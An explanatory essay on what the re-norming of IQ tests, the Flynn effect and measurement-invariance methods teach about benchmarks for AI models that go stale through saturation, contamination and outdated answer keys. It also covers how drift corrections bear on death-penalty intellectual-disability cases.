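# What the re-norming of IQ tests teaches about the decay of AI benchmarks

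## How IQ tests and AI benchmarks give a score its meaning

An intelligence quotient (IQ) is a score that shows how one person's performance on a standardised test compares with other people's, usually people of the same age in the same country. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Both become less useful over time. Publishers traditionally reissue IQ tests with fresh comparison data every 10 to 15 years, according to *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, an article on the newest Wechsler test for adults. A benchmark can stop being useful within months of its release.

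Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, has about a century of experience with ageing tests, and AI researchers have started to borrow from it. Some of its remedies suit benchmarks better than others, largely because a score means something different in each field.

### From answers to an IQ

IQ was originally a quotient. Examiners divided a child's mental age (the age at which most children can do the same tasks) by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a ten-year-old scored 125. Modern tests still use the name and an average score of 100, but they no longer calculate the score by dividing ages.

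Today an examiner presents a set of items, meaning single questions or tasks, and adds up the points. The total is the raw score. On its own it is nearly useless, since 60 points on an easy test and 60 points on a hard one are different achievements. So before publication the publisher gives the test to a norming sample, a group that resembles the population at large, and uses the sample's raw scores to build the norms: a table that turns any raw score into a standing relative to that sample. The simplest rule for filling in the table is

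IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − mean) / SD

Here x is the person's raw score, the mean is the sample's average raw score, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the sample's scores spread around that average. The 100 and the 15 are conventions, and a few publishers use 16 instead of 15.

Suppose the sample has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A raw score of 60 is one standard deviation above the mean and earns an IQ of 115. Some years later, the population's mean has risen to 53, with the same standard deviation. If the publisher tests a new sample and rebuilds the table, the same raw score of 60 earns 100 + 15 × 7/10, or 110.5, because it is now compared with a higher mean.

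A difference of four and a half points matters a good deal at the edges of the scale. An IQ of 70, a common threshold in diagnosing intellectual disability, corresponds to a raw score of 30 on the old table and 33 on the new one. If raw scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the improved population falls below 33, but only about 1.1% falls below 30. An examiner who keeps using the old table will therefore miss roughly half of the people who should score below 70.

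The group a test-taker is compared with is called the reference population, and it has to be chosen. Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025) point out in *The GRoNC*, a set of reporting guidelines for test developers, that one test can have several. A teacher advising a pupil wants to compare the pupil with children of the same age, while an employer may want to compare an applicant with all other applicants, regardless of age. Each reference population needs its own norms. Where publishers calculate these separately, the guidelines' rule of thumb for important decisions is a sample of at least 400 people from each population.

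The choice of comparison group can greatly change how IQ scores vary with age. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, used results from 1,660 adults in the norming sample of the WAIS-5, the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. On ordinary norms every age group averages about 100, because the publisher compares 80-year-olds with other 80-year-olds. Winter and colleagues instead scored the same answers against those of people aged 25 to 34, after adjusting for education. The new scores showed a decline with age, and by the mid-sixties processing speed was more than one standard deviation, or 15 points, below its peak.

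### New norms and new items

Publishers usually re-norm and revise a test at the same time. Re-norming means testing a new sample and rebuilding the norms from its scores, while revision means changing the items. The WAIS-5 has norms from 2023–24 and computes the overall IQ from seven core subtests, where its predecessor used ten. If a person's score differs between the two editions, either change could be responsible.

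The profession's terms make the distinction between revising a test's items and updating its norms even less clear. *Guidelines for the Revision and Use of Revised Psychological Tests* (Cronje, Watson and Stroud, 2022) uses a scale of light, medium and extensive revisions, and a medium revision already includes both replacing weak items and updating the norms.

In 2018, Pearson re-normed the lower levels of the NNAT3, a nonverbal ability test for schoolchildren. According to Pearson's *NNAT3 Special Report*, the items, administration and scoring stayed the same, and only the tables that convert scores for each age changed, so the results show what re-norming does by itself. Pearson scored 78,454 pupils on both sets of tables. Nearly everyone's score fell, and the average dropped from 104.3 to 99.9. The order of pupils hardly changed, with a correlation between old and new scores of 0.998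 or higher at every level of the test.

Most of that fall probably reflects a difference in who was in the two samples, rather than children getting better at the test. The original sample dates from 2014–15 and most of the new one from 2016–17. IQ performance usually improves by about three points per decade, which would account for less than one point over two years.

Newer norms can also raise scores. Pae, Wise and colleagues (2005), in *The Woodcock Reading Mastery Test*, studied 899 children in the first three grades whose teachers had referred them for reading difficulties. They scored each child's answers to the same items on both the test's 1987 norms and its 1998 norms. Average scores were 5 to 9 points higher on the newer norms, and the increase was largest among the weakest readers. About 11% of the 1998 sample were pupils in special education, while the 1987 manual gave no information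 about such pupils. The researchers could not establish that this caused the difference, but a weaker comparison group would raise scores. Their project used a score of 85 as one threshold for a reading disability, so a child could rise above it on the newer norms without reading any better.

New norms are only as good as the new sample, and even a perfect sample changes only the table that converts raw scores to IQ scores. Re-norming doesn't add harder items to a test or make leaked items secret again.

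### What a benchmark score means

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of items that a model answers correctly. There is no norming sample or conversion table, so the published number is in effect a raw score. Readers make their own comparisons, most often with rival models. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), the models with the best scores on a benchmark are generally considered the state of the art. The other common comparison is with a human baseline, the score of some group of people on the same items. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) recommends baselines because they put a system's performance into context.

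IQ tests and AI benchmarks differ because they have different purposes. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of borrowing between psychometrics and AI, observes that the two look alike because both add up or average item scores. But psychometricians start from an ability they want to measure and try to show that their items capture it. Benchmark builders mostly want to rank models on tasks, and they value breadth and difficulty more than evidence of what the items measure.

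Psychometricians distinguish between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores. A norm-referenced score, such as an IQ, compares a performance with those of a reference population. A criterion-referenced score, such as a pass on a certification exam, compares it with a fixed standard, without direct reference to how anyone else did. Some tests allow a score to be read both ways.

A criterion-referenced score needs support from outside the test. Timmerman and colleagues deny that the customary labels for bands of IQ scores have a criterion-referenced meaning, because the bands do not relate to any external criterion. By the same reasoning, most benchmark percentages are not criterion-referenced, although they look it because 85% correct stays 85% whatever other models do. Unless someone has shown what a model that scores 85% can do elsewhere, the figure gives little more than the share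 of that benchmark's questions the model answered correctly. It isn't properly norm-referenced either, since nobody sampled the rival models from a defined population.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes a way to fix both defects at once. It starts from a framework that rates each item by the cognitive demands it makes, such as quantitative reasoning or attention, and adds norms from human test-takers. It argues for using people because a population of AI models is a "very volatile" reference point. Earlier work had applied item response theory, which estimates takers' ability and items' difficulty together, but the comparison group was usually other models.

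### Four ways a score goes stale

A score can lose its meaning because test takers improve, items drift, items become known, or test takers reach the ceiling. Re-norming fully corrects only for test takers' improvement.

The classic problem in IQ testing is that average performance improves. It rose from one generation to the next through most of the twentieth century, a trend researchers call the Flynn effect, so anyone scored against an old sample got too high a score. Thompson (1977), in *Consequences of using the 1972 Stanford‐Binet intelligence scale norms*, compared 228 children's Stanford-Binet scores under the 1960 and 1972 norms and found that the newer norms gave substantially lower scores, except among the lowest-functioning children. There is no agreed age at which norms become outdated. Among the review systems that Timmerman and colleagues surveyed, one sets the limit at 8 years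 and others at 20.

The same thing happens faster with AI models. A model that leads a benchmark in spring may rank in the middle by autumn, even though its percentage score hasn't changed. Adding a model to a leaderboard crudely re-norms it, which keeps the ranking current. But the leaderboard has no stable reference population, so a rank from last year is hard to interpret without knowing which other models were on the list.

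Item drift is a change over time in how hard an item is for test-takers of the same ability. In 2015 two researchers concluded that intelligence was falling in France because a recent sample had scored below the 1999 norms of the third edition of the WAIS. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, re-analysed the data and found a significant decline only in subtests that rely on cultural knowledge. In the five subtests with a decline, about a quarter of the items had become harder for people of equal ability because the culture had changed since the test was written. New norms would bring the French average back to 100 and hide this problem, but the test would still partly measure familiarity with the culture of the 1990s.

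Benchmarks drift when their official answers go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked benchmark questions whose answers change over time, such as who holds a particular office. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of these questions, depending on the benchmark, had an outdated answer in the key. A model that gives the current answer to one of them is marked wrong. The study also found that models mostly agreed more closely with present-day facts than with the keys, so outdated keys tend to penalise better-informed answers. Re-norming doesn't fix an outdated key, so someone has to correct it or discard the question.

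Test makers have long worried that some test-takers will have seen the items before. By the 1930s the Stanford-Binet was so widely used in the United States that its 1937 revision added a second, parallel set of questions to guard against coaching, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue. The equivalent for AI models is contamination, in which benchmark items or their answers end up in a model's training data. In a textbook on AI measurement, the Stanford AIMS Lab describes a tension between making a benchmark public enough for wide adoption and keeping it private enough that developers cannot game it. New norms would correct for the average gain from a leak, but a leak rarely reaches all takers equally, and a conversion table cannot distinguish a taker who remembers the answer from one who worked it out. Cronje and colleagues therefore treat the publication of significant test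 content as a reason to revise a test earlier than planned.

Tests also have a ceiling. Once a taker answers every item correctly, the test can't measure any further improvement. Re-norming can lower the highest attainable IQ. If 60 is the highest possible raw score in the worked example above, the highest attainable IQ falls from 115 on the old norms to 110.5 on the new ones, just as more people are reaching the maximum raw score. Pearson's 2018 tables for the NNAT3 still end at 160, and a pupil who had answered every item correctly in 2015 would have found no harder ones three years later.

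At the low end of a scale, where many people share the lowest score in the table, a better calculation can sometimes distinguish between them. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* recommends computing scores for people with intellectual disabilities directly from the means and standard deviations of raw scores. This works only if the raw scores differ, so it can't distinguish between people with perfect raw scores.

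AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. The Stanford AIMS Lab uses the term "benchmark half-life" for the way benchmarks lose this ability over time, and counts it among the problems the field has barely begun to address. If two models score 98% and 99% on a benchmark of 200 items, the gap is two questions, which a couple of errors in the answer key could produce or erase. Comparing the two with a different group of models, or with people, would not change that gap, and only harder items could widen it.

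## Old and new IQ tests given to the same people

Researchers measure how far an IQ test's norms have aged by giving the old edition and its replacement to the same people. Each edition sets the average of its own norming sample at 100. Suppose a group averages 103 on an edition with norms from 1995 and 100 on one with norms from 2005. The same people took both, so the gap must come from the tests. The usual explanation is that the 2005 sample performed better than the 1995 sample. On that reading, the old norms went out of date by three points in ten years.

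People usually do better on the second IQ test they take, which would distort the comparison if everyone took the editions in the same order. When 201 people took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, those under 70 gained an average of 3.7 points and those aged 70 or over gained 2.3, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*. These gains are as large as the drift researchers are trying to measure, so they give half the group the old edition first and the other half the new one first.

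Let d be the true drift. Let p1 be the practice gain on the new edition among people who have just taken the old one, and p2 the practice gain on the old edition among people who have just taken the new one. The old edition's lead over the new one is then d − p1 in the first half of the group and d + p2 in the second half. The average of the two is

measured drift = d + (p2 − p1) / 2

If practice helps equally in both orders, its effect cancels out. If p2 is one point larger than p1, the estimate is half a point too high. Over 16 years, that adds about 0.3 points a decade, which is a small error if the rate is three points a decade but a noticeable one if the rate is one point.

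### How three points a decade became the rule

*The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984), by James Flynn, for whom the Flynn effect is named, combined studies in which the same people had taken two editions of the Stanford-Binet or Wechsler tests. Every new norming sample between 1932 and 1978 set a higher standard than the one before it, and the gaps between scores on the old and new editions added up to 13.8 points in 46 years, or three points a decade. An unrepresentative sample can produce a single gap, as probably happened with the NNAT3, but a series of gaps in the same direction over 46 years is much harder to explain that way.

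*The Flynn Effect* (Trahan and colleagues, 2014) later pooled 285 studies with 14,031 participants and estimated a drift of 2.31 points a decade. For comparisons between modern Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, the estimate was 2.93. Three points a decade is therefore about right for the tests clinicians rely on most, but somewhat too high for IQ tests in general.

The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) turned the rate into a correction. It advises clinicians who diagnose intellectual disability with an ageing test to subtract 0.3 points from the full-scale IQ for every year since the publisher collected the norms. The finding also put pressure on publishers to revise their tests more often. The 1949 edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) had stayed in use for a quarter of a century before its first revision, and clinicians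 no longer accepted such long gaps once they knew how quickly norms aged.

### A slower rate on the WAIS-5

*Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* estimates the recent rate of the effect from two counterbalanced studies in the WAIS-5 manual. In one, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took the WAIS-5 and the older WAIS-IV, on average four weeks apart. They averaged 101.6 on the old edition and 99.7 on the new one. The norms were about 16 years apart, so the 1.9-point gap is 1.2 points a decade. In the other, 98 sixteen-year-olds took the WAIS-5 and the WISC-V, a children's test with norms ten years older. The gap was 1.2 points, which is the same rate. The same kind of study found 2.6 to 2.8 points a decade when the WAIS-IV replaced the WAIS-III.

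These samples are small, but the first is probably large enough to rule out the old rate. Scores on the two adult editions correlated at 0.92. If both sets had the usual standard deviation of 15, the 95% margin of error on the 1.9-point gap is about 0.9 points either way, which puts the rate between roughly 0.7 and 1.8 points a decade. For the study of sixteen-year-olds, the same calculation gives a much wider range, from a slight decline to about 2.7 points a decade, so the exact agreement between the two studies is partly luck.

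Those margins only allow for chance in who took part, and the change in the test's content is a more serious reason for doubt. The full-scale IQ now uses seven subtests instead of ten, and the share of it that comes from working memory and processing speed fell from 40% to 28.6%. The publisher also removed the Arithmetic subtest from the working-memory score, added one called Running Digits and substantially changed another. Scores on each subtest have drifted at their own rate, so a new mix can change the overall rate even if people's performance on every subtest keeps improving as before. The paper acknowledges that this could explain at least part of the slowdown. The pandemic also fell between the two norming dates, with unknown effects.

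Allowing for the new mix would be easier if subtests drifted predictably. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, looked for a pattern in the records of 1,187 children whom researchers in Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999 on three editions of the WISC. The size of the effect varied substantially across subtests, with no discernible pattern. Nonverbal scores drifted more than verbal ones between editions, but verbal scores showed slightly larger gains in a comparison of children born in different years. Which type of score drifts more therefore depends on the method, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the WAIS-5 result comes from the change in content.

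The rate may also depend on who takes the test. Platt and colleagues (2019) studied more than 10,000 Americans aged 13 to 18 on a test of abstract reasoning. Scores rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130, but fell by 4.9 points among those below 70. They rose by 2.3 points among 13-year-olds and fell by about 1.7 among 18-year-olds. If the decline among those below 70 held for everyone with a low IQ, subtracting points for old norms would adjust their scores in the wrong direction.

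Trahan and colleagues, by contrast, found a similar rate at different ages and ability levels, and a group of 49 people with low IQs in the WAIS-III study showed a drift of 2.8 points a decade, slightly more than the main sample. The two WAIS-5 comparisons used groups with average IQs of about 100, so they provide little direct evidence about drift near 70, where a correction matters most.

### What drift does at a cut-off

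A diagnosis of intellectual disability requires a low IQ, serious difficulties with everyday functioning and onset in childhood. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual puts the IQ criterion at about 65 to 75, which is 70 plus or minus five points for measurement error. It also recommends that clinicians take the Flynn effect into account.

New norms can change who is diagnosed with intellectual disability. Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003), in *The Flynn Effect and U.S. Policies*, examined the records of children whom American schools had tested more than once. Children in the borderline and mildly disabled range lost an average of 5.6 points when schools retested them on a newly normed edition. The norms of the two editions were 17 years apart, so the standard rate of 0.3 points a year would have predicted a drop of 5.1 points. These children were also more likely to be diagnosed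 than similar children who took the same edition twice, so it is hard to attribute the drop to children falling further behind.

A child's eligibility for special education could thus depend on whether the school tested the child just before or just after it bought the new edition. When pupils over 16 move on to an adult test, old norms can inflate their scores and change their classification from intellectual disability to learning disability. They may then lose disability support in adulthood. Schools have some protection against a single misleading score, because they must re-evaluate pupils in special education every three years, and their psychologists can treat a score as a range and use their own judgement.

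A fixed cut-off leaves less room for that. For example, a person might score 74 on a test whose norms are 16 years old, when the law requires a corrected score of 70 or below.

| Source of the rate | Points per decade | Points subtracted | Corrected IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIDD correction | 3.0 | 4.8 | 69.2 |
| Trahan and colleagues, modern Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests | 2.93 | 4.7 | 69.3 |
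| Trahan and colleagues, all studies | 2.31 | 3.7 | 70.3 |
| WAIS-5 comparisons | 1.2 | 1.9 | 72.1 |

The person's answers are the same in every row, but the person meets the criterion only at rates of 2.5 points a decade or more. One of Trahan and colleagues' two estimates is above that rate and the other is below it, so even someone who trusts their meta-analysis completely has to decide which of its averages applies.

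### The correction in death penalty cases

American courts face this problem because of *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), in which the US Supreme Court held that executing a person with an intellectual disability violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The Court left the definition of intellectual disability largely to the states, and most include an IQ threshold. Defendants often have scores from several tests taken over many years. They must show that the disability began in childhood, so their old school records matter, and they can't retake a childhood test on better norms.

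*Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* describes a prisoner, given the pseudonym Jerome D., whose life may have depended on the assumed rate of drift. To meet the state's IQ criterion for a diagnosis, he needed a corrected score of 75 or below. He took four Wechsler tests between 1991 and 2009, and every corrected score was above 76. In 2024 he scored 80 on the WAIS-IV, whose norms were by then 16.5 years old. The standard correction subtracted five points, which brought him to 75 and met the criterion. A correction of 1.2 points a decade would have left him at 78, too high for a diagnosis. The uncorrected 80 was his second-highest score in 33 years, and it became his lowest after correction only because the norms were so old.

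Federal and state courts typically apply the correction, according to a 2011 review cited in the same paper, but there are exceptions. In *Thomas v. Allen* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld an Alabama ruling in which the trial judge had taken the Flynn effect into account. But in *Smith v. State*, decided the same year, Oklahoma's highest criminal court held that the effect was irrelevant under that state's statute.

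The Supreme Court has ruled on a different source of error, the chance variation in a person's score from one testing to another. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), it rejected Florida's practice of treating any score above 70 as final and required courts to consider the test's standard error of measurement, which describes this variation. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), it applied this rule to a score of 74 with a range of 69 to 79. Because the range included 70, the Texas court had to consider how well the defendant functioned in everyday life.

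A range around the score allows for measurement error, which can push a score either way, but it does not correct for drift. As a population keeps improving, old norms inflate everyone's score. Under *Moore*, the person in the table who scored 74 would get past the IQ stage without any correction for drift, provided the range was as wide as it was in that case. The assumed rate of drift then matters most for people who scored a few points higher, such as Jerome D.

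In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should weigh several IQ scores together. Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama jury convicted of murder, had taken five IQ tests over some 35 years and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires an IQ of 70 or below for a finding of intellectual disability. A federal district court had called the IQ evidence a close case, considered Smith's everyday functioning as well, and concluded that he was intellectually disabled. On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, which left that ruling in place. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, the Court has still not resolved whether and how states may consider multiple scores.

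No justice mentioned the Flynn effect, although it bears on the methods they discussed. Justice Alito's dissent recommended combining the scores statistically, taking their median, or asking an expert where they cluster. Each of these methods works best if a point means the same on every test. Scores from tests with norms of different ages don't meet that condition until someone has corrected each score. The median of Smith's scores is 74, but without the age of each test's norms, we can't tell which population that 74 compares him to.

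Alito also argued that a person's higher scores are likely to be more accurate, because anxiety, lack of sleep and deliberate failure all lower a score. His dissent cited a psychiatry handbook that sees "no reason why" a score would overestimate someone's intelligence. Old norms and practice can both make a score too high. In a second case from the WAIS-5 paper, a boy scored 72 on the WISC at the age of ten and a half, 76 nine months later and 87 at twelve and a half, all on the same edition. The paper attributes the rise to repeated testing. It would also adjust the first score down into the 60s, because the norms were 16 years old at the time.

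With no national rule, the state where a trial takes place can decide the outcome, as the title of the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual disability geography and a life or death decision* (2026) suggests. In Oklahoma, a single IQ score above 75 rules out intellectual disability. Judge Tymkovich explained in *Fuston v. Quick* (August 2026) that a federal appeals court let a death sentence stand there because the prisoner had once scored 81, despite other scores below 75. Even if Oklahoma accepted the correction, it would lower an 81 to 75 only if the test's norms were 20 years old at the standard rate, or 50 years old at the WAIS-5 rate.

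Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee an outcome either. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, reported that Victor Saldaño was likely to be executed although experts for both sides had found him ineligible. Law360's *Justices Hear Texas Challenge Of 'Unavailable' Habeas Claim* covers another Texas dispute, over whether a prisoner may bring a fresh claim under new diagnostic standards. The answer could affect old cases if the AAIDD ever revises its correction.

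### Which years the rate has to cover

The right rate for correcting a score is the rate at which the norms aged between the norming of the test and the day the person took it. Researchers can measure that rate only once the next edition has its own norms. While the WAIS-IV was in use, examiners who subtracted 0.3 points a year were assuming that a rate from earlier decades still held. They would have subtracted 3.6 points for someone tested in 2020, when the norms were about 12 years old. The WAIS-5 comparison later implied a correction of 1.4 points. The rate from that comparison describes the years from about 2008 to 2023, so it is the wrong rate for an earlier test, such as the one Jerome D. took in 1991. Nobody yet knows how quickly the WAIS-5's own norms are ageing.

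For a new assessment, the practical choice is a test with recent norms, because correcting the score at any reasonable rate then gives nearly the same result. If the norms are two years old, correcting by 3 points a decade instead of 1.2 changes the score by less than half a point. If only an old score exists, an honest correction would give a range of results based on the rates measured for that period and for people of similar ability. Neither approach depends on whether people have become more intelligent or only better at the tests, because an IQ is a comparison with other people either way.

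The design is easier to use with AI models than with people. A saved copy of a model does not learn from taking a test, so a laboratory can run it on two editions of a benchmark in either order without correcting for practice. The laboratory can also run last year's models on this year's test. But benchmark percentages, unlike IQ scores, are not tied to a norming sample. If a model scores 85% on the old edition and 70% on the new one, the gap shows that the new items are harder for that model, but not how much AI models in general have improved between editions.

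Measuring that improvement requires results from successive generations of models, and the rate can go out of date, as it did for IQ. American IQ gains stayed roughly steady for most of a century, but if the WAIS-5 estimate is right, the standard correction for the latest interval was two and a half times as large as it should have been. AI progress has a much shorter record and comes in uneven steps as companies release new models. A developer who used last year's rate of improvement to adjust an old score or a safety threshold would have even less reason to expect that rate to hold.

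## One unchanged test over many years

Researchers can also keep a test the same and give it to successive generations. The Norwegian Armed Forces have given young men the same intelligence test every year since 1954. An unchanged test avoids the problem with the WAIS-5, where new content may account for part of the apparent slowdown.

An unchanged test can measure something different over time, because the people who take it change in more than ability. A word that every conscript knew in 1954 may be obscure to conscripts two generations later. A change in average scores could therefore reflect a change in general ability, in one narrow skill or in how familiar the items are. The same three explanations are possible when this year's AI models beat last year's on an old benchmark.

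### Checking that a test still measures the same thing

A change in scores reflects a change in ability only if the test has measurement invariance. This means that people of equal ability have the same expected score on each item, whichever cohort (here, the group tested in a given year) they belong to. In symbols,

E(X | θ, cohort) = E(X | θ)

Here X is the score on an item, θ is the ability the test is meant to measure, and E(X | θ) is the average score among people with that level of ability. For an item scored only as right or wrong, this average is the chance of a right answer.

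Nobody can observe θ directly, so researchers estimate it from the pattern of scores. One method is a factor model, which assumes that

score on subtest j = νⱼ + λⱼ × θ + error

The loading, λ, describes how strongly the subtest depends on the ability. The intercept, ν, is the expected score of someone whose θ is zero. Researchers first fit the model to each cohort separately. Then they constrain the loadings, the intercepts and finally the amount of error to be equal across cohorts, and check whether the model still fits about as well. If it does, the test is strictly invariant.

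If loadings and intercepts stay the same, each subtest's average must change by its loading times the change in average ability. Suppose a matrix test has a loading of 8 points and a vocabulary test has a loading of 6. If average ability rises by half a unit, average scores should rise by 4 points on the matrix test and 3 on the vocabulary test. If the matrix average instead rises by 8 points and the vocabulary average doesn't change, a rise in the shared ability can't fully explain the results.

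To test for differential item functioning, researchers match people from two cohorts on ability, usually estimated from the rest of the test, and compare how often they answer each item correctly. If 70% of the earlier cohort got an item right and only 50% of equally able people in the later cohort did, the item has become harder.

Neither method can detect a change that affects every item equally. In the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, the chance of a right answer depends only on θ − z, the taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. If every item becomes easier by the same amount, the answers look the same as if everyone's ability had risen by that amount.

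### What changed in Norway, France and Germany

The Norwegian test has three parts: figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) used factor models to find out why scores rose until 1993 and then fell. In one model, the year of testing could influence general ability and, separately, each part of the test. Changes in general ability explained neither trend. The rise came mainly from figure matrices, and the later decline mainly from word similarities and mathematical reasoning.

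*Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a summary on the forum of the testing company RiotIQ, gives the researchers' explanations for the decline. Some of the vocabulary has become antiquated, and Norwegian schools have moved from calculation by hand towards mathematical concepts. An old-fashioned word makes an item harder even for someone whose vocabulary is as large as ever, which is item drift, whereas a pupil who has practised less arithmetic really is worse at it. Average scores on the two parts can't show how much of the decline is of each kind.

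Matrix scores have been steady for about a generation. Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson (2024), in *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test*, found that a model with a single ability fitted the matrix items well in every year they studied. This supports treating the earlier rise in scores as a gain in one skill. But the test measured high scorers imprecisely, so it may have missed later gains among the best conscripts.

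Other long-running tests have failed the invariance check. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five intelligence tests in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* and concluded that rising abilities alone could not explain the score gains. *Comparability of IQ scores over time* (2009) compared 2,173 Estonian students who took the same test in the 1930s, the late 1990s or 2006. Scores had risen by 0.79 standard deviations, or about 12 IQ points, but the test was not strictly invariant, so a score from the 1930s is not directly comparable with one from 2006.

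Item drift can also look like a decline in ability, as it did in France. Gonthier and colleagues found that the decline on each subtest correlated at 0.95 with its cultural load, or how much it depends on knowledge of a particular culture. The 2015 study that first reported the decline had argued for a biological cause, but a biological cause would be unlikely to lower scores in proportion to cultural load.

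German pupils' scores fell on a test that passed the check. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 19,474 pupils, mostly aged 15, who took a 16-item reasoning test in 2012, 2018 or 2022. Each item showed a sequence of figures, and pupils had to choose the two that came next. The strictest factor model fitted almost as well as the loosest, at 0.964 against 0.968 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Raw scores fell by the equivalent of 5.17 IQ points a decade, and the model's estimate of ability fell by 4.68.

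Most of the fall happened between 2012 and 2018, when the test also moved from paper to computer. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that invariance rules out the new format as the cause. Invariance is evidence that the format didn't make some items harder than others. But if working on a screen made all 16 items harder to a similar degree, the effect would look like a loss of ability in the model. A study that gave both formats to pupils in the same year could show whether the new format caused the fall.

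### Specific gains can be real gains

Fox and Mitchum (2014) argue in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* that a real improvement in thinking can cause a gain to fail the invariance check, so the failure doesn't prove that the gain is an artefact. In their view, later generations have become better at seeing abstract similarities between things that look different. If so, people from a later cohort should do better on the most abstract items than people of the same overall ability from an earlier cohort.

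Fox and Mitchum tested this on two 30-item tests in which takers continue a series of letters or of months and days. In the series *aybycydy*, every second letter is *y* and the others follow the alphabet, so the next letter is *e*. The series *abbacddceff* also continues with *e*, but the taker has to notice that each group of four ends with the letter it began with, even though every group uses different letters. They classified the items by how abstract they were and then compared two cohorts of the same age, 20 years apart. As predicted, the later cohort showed more abstract reasoning at the same level of overall ability.

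Because the researchers predicted which items would show the difference, this is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the results afterwards. It is also compatible with the Norwegian findings, since conscripts in 1993 may well have been better at matrix problems than conscripts in 1957 without being better at everything an IQ test is supposed to cover. Whether that counts as higher intelligence depends on the definition. Someone using the score needs to know whether the improved skill helps with anything besides the test.

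### What item-level results can show about a benchmark

Suppose models released in 2026 score higher on a 2023 benchmark than models from 2023 did. The overall scores can't explain the gain, but results for each item would narrow the possibilities. If general ability rose, scores should rise throughout the benchmark, except on items that were already easy or are still far too hard. If one skill improved, such as doing long calculations, the gains would be concentrated in items that need that skill and would reappear on new items that need it. If the gain were an artefact, it would depend on something irrelevant to ability, such as how long an item had been online or which answer the key gave.

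Evaluators produce item-level data every time they run a benchmark and routinely discard the data once they have the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish the data. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items.

One of its examples uses MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a version designed to be harder. 72 models from after June 2024 generally scored higher on MMLU-Pro than 66 models from before November 2023 had on MMLU. The newer models might be more capable, or they might have seen more of the questions, and total scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Item-level results can't either in this case, because the two groups answered different questions. An invariance check would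 need old and new models to answer the same ones, which is easy to arrange if someone has kept the old models.

The archive revealed more about a task from bAbI, an older benchmark, that was meant to measure basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped 1,000 such items by how models' results on them varied together, and the groups followed the correct answer. One contained only items with the answer "sheep", and another consisted almost entirely of items with the answer "wolf". Differences between models therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, so a new model could score higher or lower on some of these items without being any better or worse at deduction.

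A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro was more encouraging. The main differences between models seemed to follow types of reasoning, such as multi-step quantitative work, more than school subjects. This fits the designers' aim of demanding more reasoning, but the evidence is tentative because GPT-5 proposed the label for each type after reading 100 representative items, and the researchers then revised it. If the result is right, breaking a gain down by subject could hide a specific improvement that cuts across physics, economics and psychology.

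One objection is that publishing items and answers makes contamination worse. The paper replies that developers can filter known items out of their training data, and that evaluators can delay publication or restrict access. Filtering depends on developers being willing to do it. Delay is safer, but then outsiders can't check a score while people are still using it to choose between models.

### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

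Benchmarks also contain mistakes, such as ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. Finding them by reading thousands of questions takes a lot of work. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to choose which questions experts should read first.

Models are commonly summarised by their average score. If that average contains everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, the items must measure a single ability and follow the Rasch model. A more able model then has a better chance of answering each item correctly. No two items should therefore be negatively correlated across the whole group of models, and each item should be positively correlated with the total score. An item that breaks either rule is suspect. If its answer key is wrong, for example, the best models may lose the point by answering correctly.

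The researchers first tried this on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems in which earlier reviewers had judged 88 of 997 questions invalid. They found the invalid questions faster with their statistics than with simpler methods, although no single statistic was enough to find them all. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions they checked.

Correcting faulty items in a benchmark can greatly change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third-lowest on GSM8K before the revision and second-highest after it. When most models answer nearly every question correctly, faulty items can make up a large share of the remaining errors and so strongly affect the ranking.

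A suspicious pattern does not prove that an item is faulty. If a benchmark mixes several skills, a good item may require one that otherwise strong models lack. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the final decision to experts.

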